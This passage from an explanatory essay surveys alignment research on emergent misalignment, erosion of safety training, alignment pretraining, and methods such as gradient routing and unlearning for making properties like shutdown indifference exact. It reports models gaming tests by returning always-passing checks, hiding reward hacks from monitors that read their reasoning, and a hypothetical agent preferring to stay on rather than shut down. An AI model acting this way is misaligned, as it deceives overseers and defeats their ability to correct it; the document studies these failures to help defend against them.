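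In this example, a run that started at the narrow solution would stay there because the loss is already zero. The language models moved away from their narrow solutions, which had a higher loss than the broad ones, so the medical data must also favour the broad solution.

Commenters on the post by Soligo and colleagues suggested a reason why training favours broad misalignment over narrow misalignment. A narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and it is rarely certain. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9. A narrow model that is 95 percent sure the question is medical gives that answer a probability of about 0.855, which raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.157. If the question is about jaw pain, which might be dental, and the narrow model is only 10 percent sure it is medical, the loss is 2.4. Another commenter doubted this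 explanation because models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Nobody in the discussion had tested the explanation.

The training loss therefore partly favours the broad solution, but it does not reward misbehaviour on other subjects. That misbehaviour comes from the parameterisation, because pretraining left the model with an efficient way to change its answers on many subjects at once. A developer who looked only at the training loss would see a better fit and no sign of the wider harm.

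Neither solution is exact. The broad model still answered most general questions acceptably, and the narrow model's score of zero does not mean that it has zero probability of giving a misaligned answer. A model that gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time would give none in a test of 400 answers about two-thirds of the time. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored zero, but they gave misaligned answers when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters, so the penalty had hidden the broad tendency without removing it. With stronger penalties, scaling did not bring it back.

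### How far the preference extends

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and another study that measured rates well under 1 percent. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer evaluation prompts substantially change the measured rate.

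Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to avoid the broad solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences they found were small and shrank as they used more test questions. They could not tell whether the runs had reached the same minimum or different minima with the same problem.

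The training data make a larger difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice data as code, or code data as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.

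Li and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction of misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. Training therefore has no single misaligned state to converge to, and the data help determine where it ends up, as they do with the widest-margin boundary.

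### Safety training that wears off

Emergent misalignment starts from a model that developers have already trained to be safe, so it also raises the question of how durable safety training is. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, and calls this *elasticity*.

In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model approaching its pretraining behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with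 more pretraining.

A second experiment took models saved at successive stages of fine-tuning and trained them to imitate each other's answers. Training a later model to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.0002. This is weaker evidence because the two directions use different target answers, and the earlier model's answers may be easier to predict.

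Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by the sizes of the datasets. In their theory, a small amount of new data disturbs a model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But they assume that the model is fitting all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages, and the pretraining loss no longer contributes to the gradient once pretraining is over.

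Training on the unsafe responses also directly rewards unsafe behaviour, so the main experiment does not show that safety weakens without that reward. Harmless data can weaken safety too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links this effect to examples with large gradients, where the safe model's predictions differ most from the answers in the data.

### A pull in both directions

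Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give an explanation that does not depend on dataset sizes. When a model trains on example answers, each step raises the probability of the answers in the data (what they call the *driving force*) and lowers the probability of the answers the model currently gives (the *rebound force*).

In the simplest version of their theory, a model has only two possible answers and gives the safe one with probability s. If a share p of the training answers is safe, each step changes s in proportion to

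s(1 − s) · [(1 − 2s) + (2p − 1)].

The term 1 − 2s is the rebound force, and 2p − 1 is the driving force. Their sum is 2(p − s), so training moves the model toward p, the proportion in the data. The rebound force alone pulls toward an even split, whatever the model did after pretraining, so it works against both safe and unsafe habits.

The theory also predicts that the rebound is stronger when a model's answers are less varied. If the model always refuses harmful requests with the same sentence, the pull away from refusing is ten times as strong as it would be with ten equally likely refusals.

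The experiments by Huang and colleagues fit these predictions, although they could not measure the two forces directly. Safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models recovered after only a few steps of harmless training. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied safe answers lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

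In a third stage, Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had returned to about its original level and repeated the first stage of training. Models with longer first stages relearned the behaviour faster, so the models had not simply returned to their pretrained state. A model that seems to have recovered from emergent misalignment may therefore relapse after a few steps of harmful training.

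These results suggest that later training can weaken a property that fine-tuning instils late, unless the new data or reward continue to correct departures from it. A design that tolerates small errors may survive some weakening, but exact indifference to shutdown would not. The experiments do not show that the pretrained behaviour is an exact attractor, because they measured average scores on test prompts and the earlier training still left a trace.

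### Earlier training

Instilling a property during pretraining may make it last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. In test situations where an AI could choose an aligned or a misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned one 45 percent of the time. When about 1 percent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9 percent. On questions about situations the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

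The difference persisted after all the models received the same safety and helpfulness fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the positive documents chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) similarly reports that models with safety built into pretraining retain it substantially better under later fine-tuning than models that learn it only after pretraining.

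But early training does not always determine how a model behaves after fine-tuning. Pretraining on documents about misbehaving AI systems raised a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent, yet after fine-tuning it did better than the ordinary model. If fine-tuned models simply returned to their pretraining behaviour, it should have stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

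The property also need not be present from the start, since adding the positive documents only in the last 10 percent of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Whether a property lasts may therefore depend on the kind of training as well as its timing. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal update from Google DeepMind, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with fine-tuning on example answers, not to reinforcement learning, but warns that this may not hold for other models.

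Even the best rates in these tests are far from exact. Positive documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that it occurred with all four pretraining mixtures that Tice and colleagues tested.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also strongly favour a property that only resembles the one developers want. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

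*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent over the same period.

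If we take the 26 percent as a rough measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

Training that penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut can still reward it for taking the shortcut silently. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while a shortcut always passes and gets 1. If mentioning the shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.7, a shortcut the model mentions gets 0.3, which is less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still gets 1. Honest work also avoids the penalty, but it passes less often, so the reward favours the silent shortcut.

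The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so even the property that training directly favoured, reasoning that doesn't mention hacks, was far from exact.

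Developers need to know which pressures produce a change like this before they can correct it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how different pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Google's simpler approach is not to deliberately penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it gives this run as an example of why.

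## Building an exact structure into training on purpose

When training does not favour an exact property by itself, developers can change the model so that training does favour it, or impose an equality that training cannot break. Both approaches work for equations between known weights, but they cannot yet produce an agent that is exactly indifferent to shutdown, because nobody knows which equation would create that indifference.

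### Making an equality attract

Weight decay can hold a network on a mirror symmetry, and Ziyin turned this into a method called *differentiable constraint by symmetry* (DCS). The developer chooses a quantity that should be zero, rewrites it as a product of two new parameters and applies weight decay to both. In general form, the model's weights become

θ = (I − P)v + (Pw) ⊙ (Pu).

Here P projects onto the part that should be zero, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and v, w and u are trainable vectors. The loss has an added penalty of α(‖w‖² + ‖u‖²).

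This formula works when P picks out individual weights, but not when the goal is to make two weights equal. The entry-by-entry product of (a, −a) and (b, −b) is (ab, ab), which adds the same amount to both weights, so the model could never make them differ. The developer can instead use the product for the difference itself:

θ₁ = m + ab and θ₂ = m − ab.

Suppose the data alone would set the weights to 1.3 and 0.7, with the loss ½(θ₁ − 1.3)² + ½(θ₂ − 0.7)². In the new parameters, the total loss is

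(m − 1)² + (ab − 0.3)² + α(a² + b²).

The difference between the weights is written as a product of two factors, so, as before, weight decay on the factors acts as an L1 penalty on the difference. With α = 0.1, the weights settle at 1.2 and 0.8. With any α of 0.3 or more, both weights equal 1 at the minimum. If α is 0.5, they stay equal even if the data change to favour 1.4 and 0.6. Gradient descent reaches this equality only in the limit.

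Ziyin tested DCS on a ResNet18 by writing every weight as a product of two factors. After 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, this model and an ordinary ResNet18 both reached about 93 percent test accuracy. Many weights in the factorised model were below one millionth, and setting them to zero did not discernibly change its performance. Training took about as long as usual and used less than 10 percent more memory at a batch size of 128. The experiment shows that DCS is practical for zeroing individual weights, but it did not test other equations.

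### Imposing an equality directly

A developer can also make the two weights equal without relying on attraction. One way is *projection*, in which the program replaces both weights with their average after every training step. In the example, a step from (1, 1) leads to (1.03, 0.97), and averaging returns both weights to 1. The weights are equal after every projected step, no matter how strongly the data favor unequal weights, but a single later step without projection makes them unequal.

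*Weight sharing* replaces the two weights with one number, m, which the model uses in both places, so no update can make the two uses differ. The measure-zero objection doesn't apply, because the space that training explores no longer contains unequal settings. Convolutional networks share weights this way when they apply one filter at every position in an image.

Developers can also make a relation between outputs hold exactly. Suppose a language model chooses option A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. A program that runs both orders and averages the two probabilities gives 0.55 whichever order it receives. The order then has no effect on the final answer, whatever the model's weights are.

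| Method | What it guarantees | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| DCS | A minimum at the equality, if weight decay is strong enough | A stronger pull from new data |
| Projection | Equality after every projected step | Training without the projection |
| Weight sharing | Equality for any data and any optimiser | Giving each use its own weight |
| Fixed output | A relation between outputs, for any weights | Bypassing the output stage |

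For shutdown, a network could compute a single value and return it as the utility of both staying on and shutting down, so the two outputs would be exactly equal. But if another part of the network chose the actions, it could still favour staying on.

A recent use of projection in language models shows how narrow such a guarantee can be. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small set of added weights to suppress harmful answers. The method finds the internal directions that harmless questions on the same subjects mainly use and filters them out of the input to the added weights, so those weights have exactly no effect along them. The models kept 100 percent accuracy on the matched harmless questions. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent in Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent in Gemma-3-4B-IT. The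 projection was equally exact in both models, but it guaranteed only what would stay the same, while the suppression of harmful answers came from ordinary training.

### Confining a capability to removable weights

Setting weights to zero after training is easy, but it is hard to know which weights hold an unwanted capability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the developer reserves some parameters for that capability before training. In chosen layers, training examples labelled as relevant to the capability update only the reserved parameters. The developer deletes these parameters after training.

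Labels are never complete, so the effect of unlabelled examples matters. Suppose a model's skill at Spanish is r + f, where f is a reserved parameter and r an ordinary one. Both start at zero, and the loss on Spanish text is (r + f − 1)². Labelled text moves only f, while unlabelled text moves both equally. If half the text is labelled, f moves twice as fast as r, and training ends with f at 2/3 and r at 1/3. Deleting f then leaves a third of the skill. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled text and trained r alone, the remaining text would have brought r to 1. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. The reserved parameters reduce the error on unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

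In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. It computes all the gradients on a labelled example as usual, then sets those for the ordinary parameters to zero. On some of the other text, it switches off the reserved parameters so the model learns to work without them.

One test of this leakage used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

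### What remains after removal

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "RNA", to reserved parameters. Deleting those parameters raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so most of the immediate effect was general damage. They then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two virology documents. The loss on virology remained 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text, so some of the removal lasted, but far less than there had first appeared to be.

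Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much further training it needed to match the biology knowledge of a normally trained model. It needed 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training, with a method called RMU, needed only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. Masking during the first model's training slowed its learning of other subjects by about 5 percent.

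Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several subjects its own removable module, a method they call GRAM. They score a model by how far an ordinary model trained on all the data had to get through its training to do equally well. On children's stories about removed topics, the scores were:

| Method | After removal | After brief retraining on the topics |
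|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Never training on the topics | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a module sets its weights to exactly zero, but some of the capability remains. Even a model that has never seen a story about aliens can predict much of one, because it has learned English and storytelling from other stories. GRAM comes close to the result of never training on a topic, which is as much as one could expect of it.

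In a larger test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, GRAM did better than filtering when only half the data was labeled, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. The gap between retained and removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in its production models, and that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

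These methods build in the separation from the start of training, whereas *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge that a model already has. Its method works on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Hazardous text updates only the experts marked for removal, and general text cannot use those experts. According to the paper, the hazardous knowledge in the original experts should decay because nothing supports it any longer. But losing support does not itself remove that knowledge, so the decay depends on general training overwriting it.

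### Removing a behaviour

Indifference to shutdown concerns behaviour, so removing a behaviour is a closer test of routing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags some of the cheating, and flagged attempts update only a removable set of weights. The monitor's verdict doesn't change the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding its cheating.

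In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return the code that checked its answer. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, which the monitor flagged, or by removing part of the check, which the monitor did not flag. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using the first cheat but used the second in about 26 percent of its answers. With routing, the full model used the first cheat in up to 38 percent of answers, but deleting the removable weights cut all cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the remaining model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model had before training.

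The success depended partly on the model finding the detected cheat first, because once it was earning full reward from that cheat, it had little to gain from the undetected one. Ward and colleagues warn that routing can fail if what the removable weights learn from detected cheating does not carry over to other kinds. Useful skills can also end up in the removable weights and be lost when those weights are removed.

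They also trained the larger Qwen3-32B on examples of coding work. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30 percent. This is a strong result, but it comes from a single training run, and 99 tasks are too few to rule out occasional cheating.

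### The missing equation

A knife-edge design requires removing a preference entirely. Let δ again be the utility of staying on minus the utility of shutting down, and suppose δ = δ₁ + δ₂, where δ₁ comes from a removable module and δ₂ comes from the rest of the network. Deleting the module makes δ₁ exactly zero, but if δ₂ is 0.01, the agent still prefers to stay on.

DCS, projection and weight sharing are all limited to properties that can be written as an equation between quantities a program can compute during training, such as θ₁ = θ₂. Indifference and corrigibility describe what an agent would do across a vast range of situations, and nobody can yet write either as an equation between weights.

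Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, might supply such a structure. Suppose researchers found a direction n in a model's internal activations h such that n·h measured the model's preference for staying on. If n has length 1, replacing h with h − (n·h)n makes the measured preference exactly zero. But the model would be indifferent to shutdown only if n captured the whole preference and later layers could not reconstruct it from other activations.

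Current results suggest that researchers can find directions with a large effect, but not a complete one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. According to a Chinese news article about the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 such models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training, even though some scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter. The article also reports that, for two of the forgetting methods, removing a single direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

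That direction clearly mattered, but removing it did not restore every answer. The study also shows that a behavioural test can miss something a model still contains, so a model could pass a test of indifference and still have the preference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that networks are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove capabilities precisely after training. Gradient routing partly avoids this problem by choosing beforehand where a capability will be located, but it still needs labelled examples. A developer could label attempts to interfere with a shutdown button, but could not easily label a slight preference that has never affected a choice.

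### Whether the network can rebuild what was removed

Even if the equation is correct, enforcing it might not stop training from changing the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has strength b + c, training rewards a strength of 1 through the loss (b + c − 1)², and the developer fixes b at zero. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent brings c from 0 to 0.89 in ten steps and then on towards 1, so the behaviour returns even though b stays at zero. To prevent this, the developer would have to constrain every way the model can produce the behaviour or stop rewarding it.

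If training stops once the developer has deleted a module, the model cannot relearn it in its weights. A user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this. A capable enough model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from what it retains. If training continues, the relearning experiments show that removing a capability increases the amount of data needed to restore it but does not prevent its return. Developers usually continue training by fine-tuning a model after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that would strengthen or erode the separation between modules.
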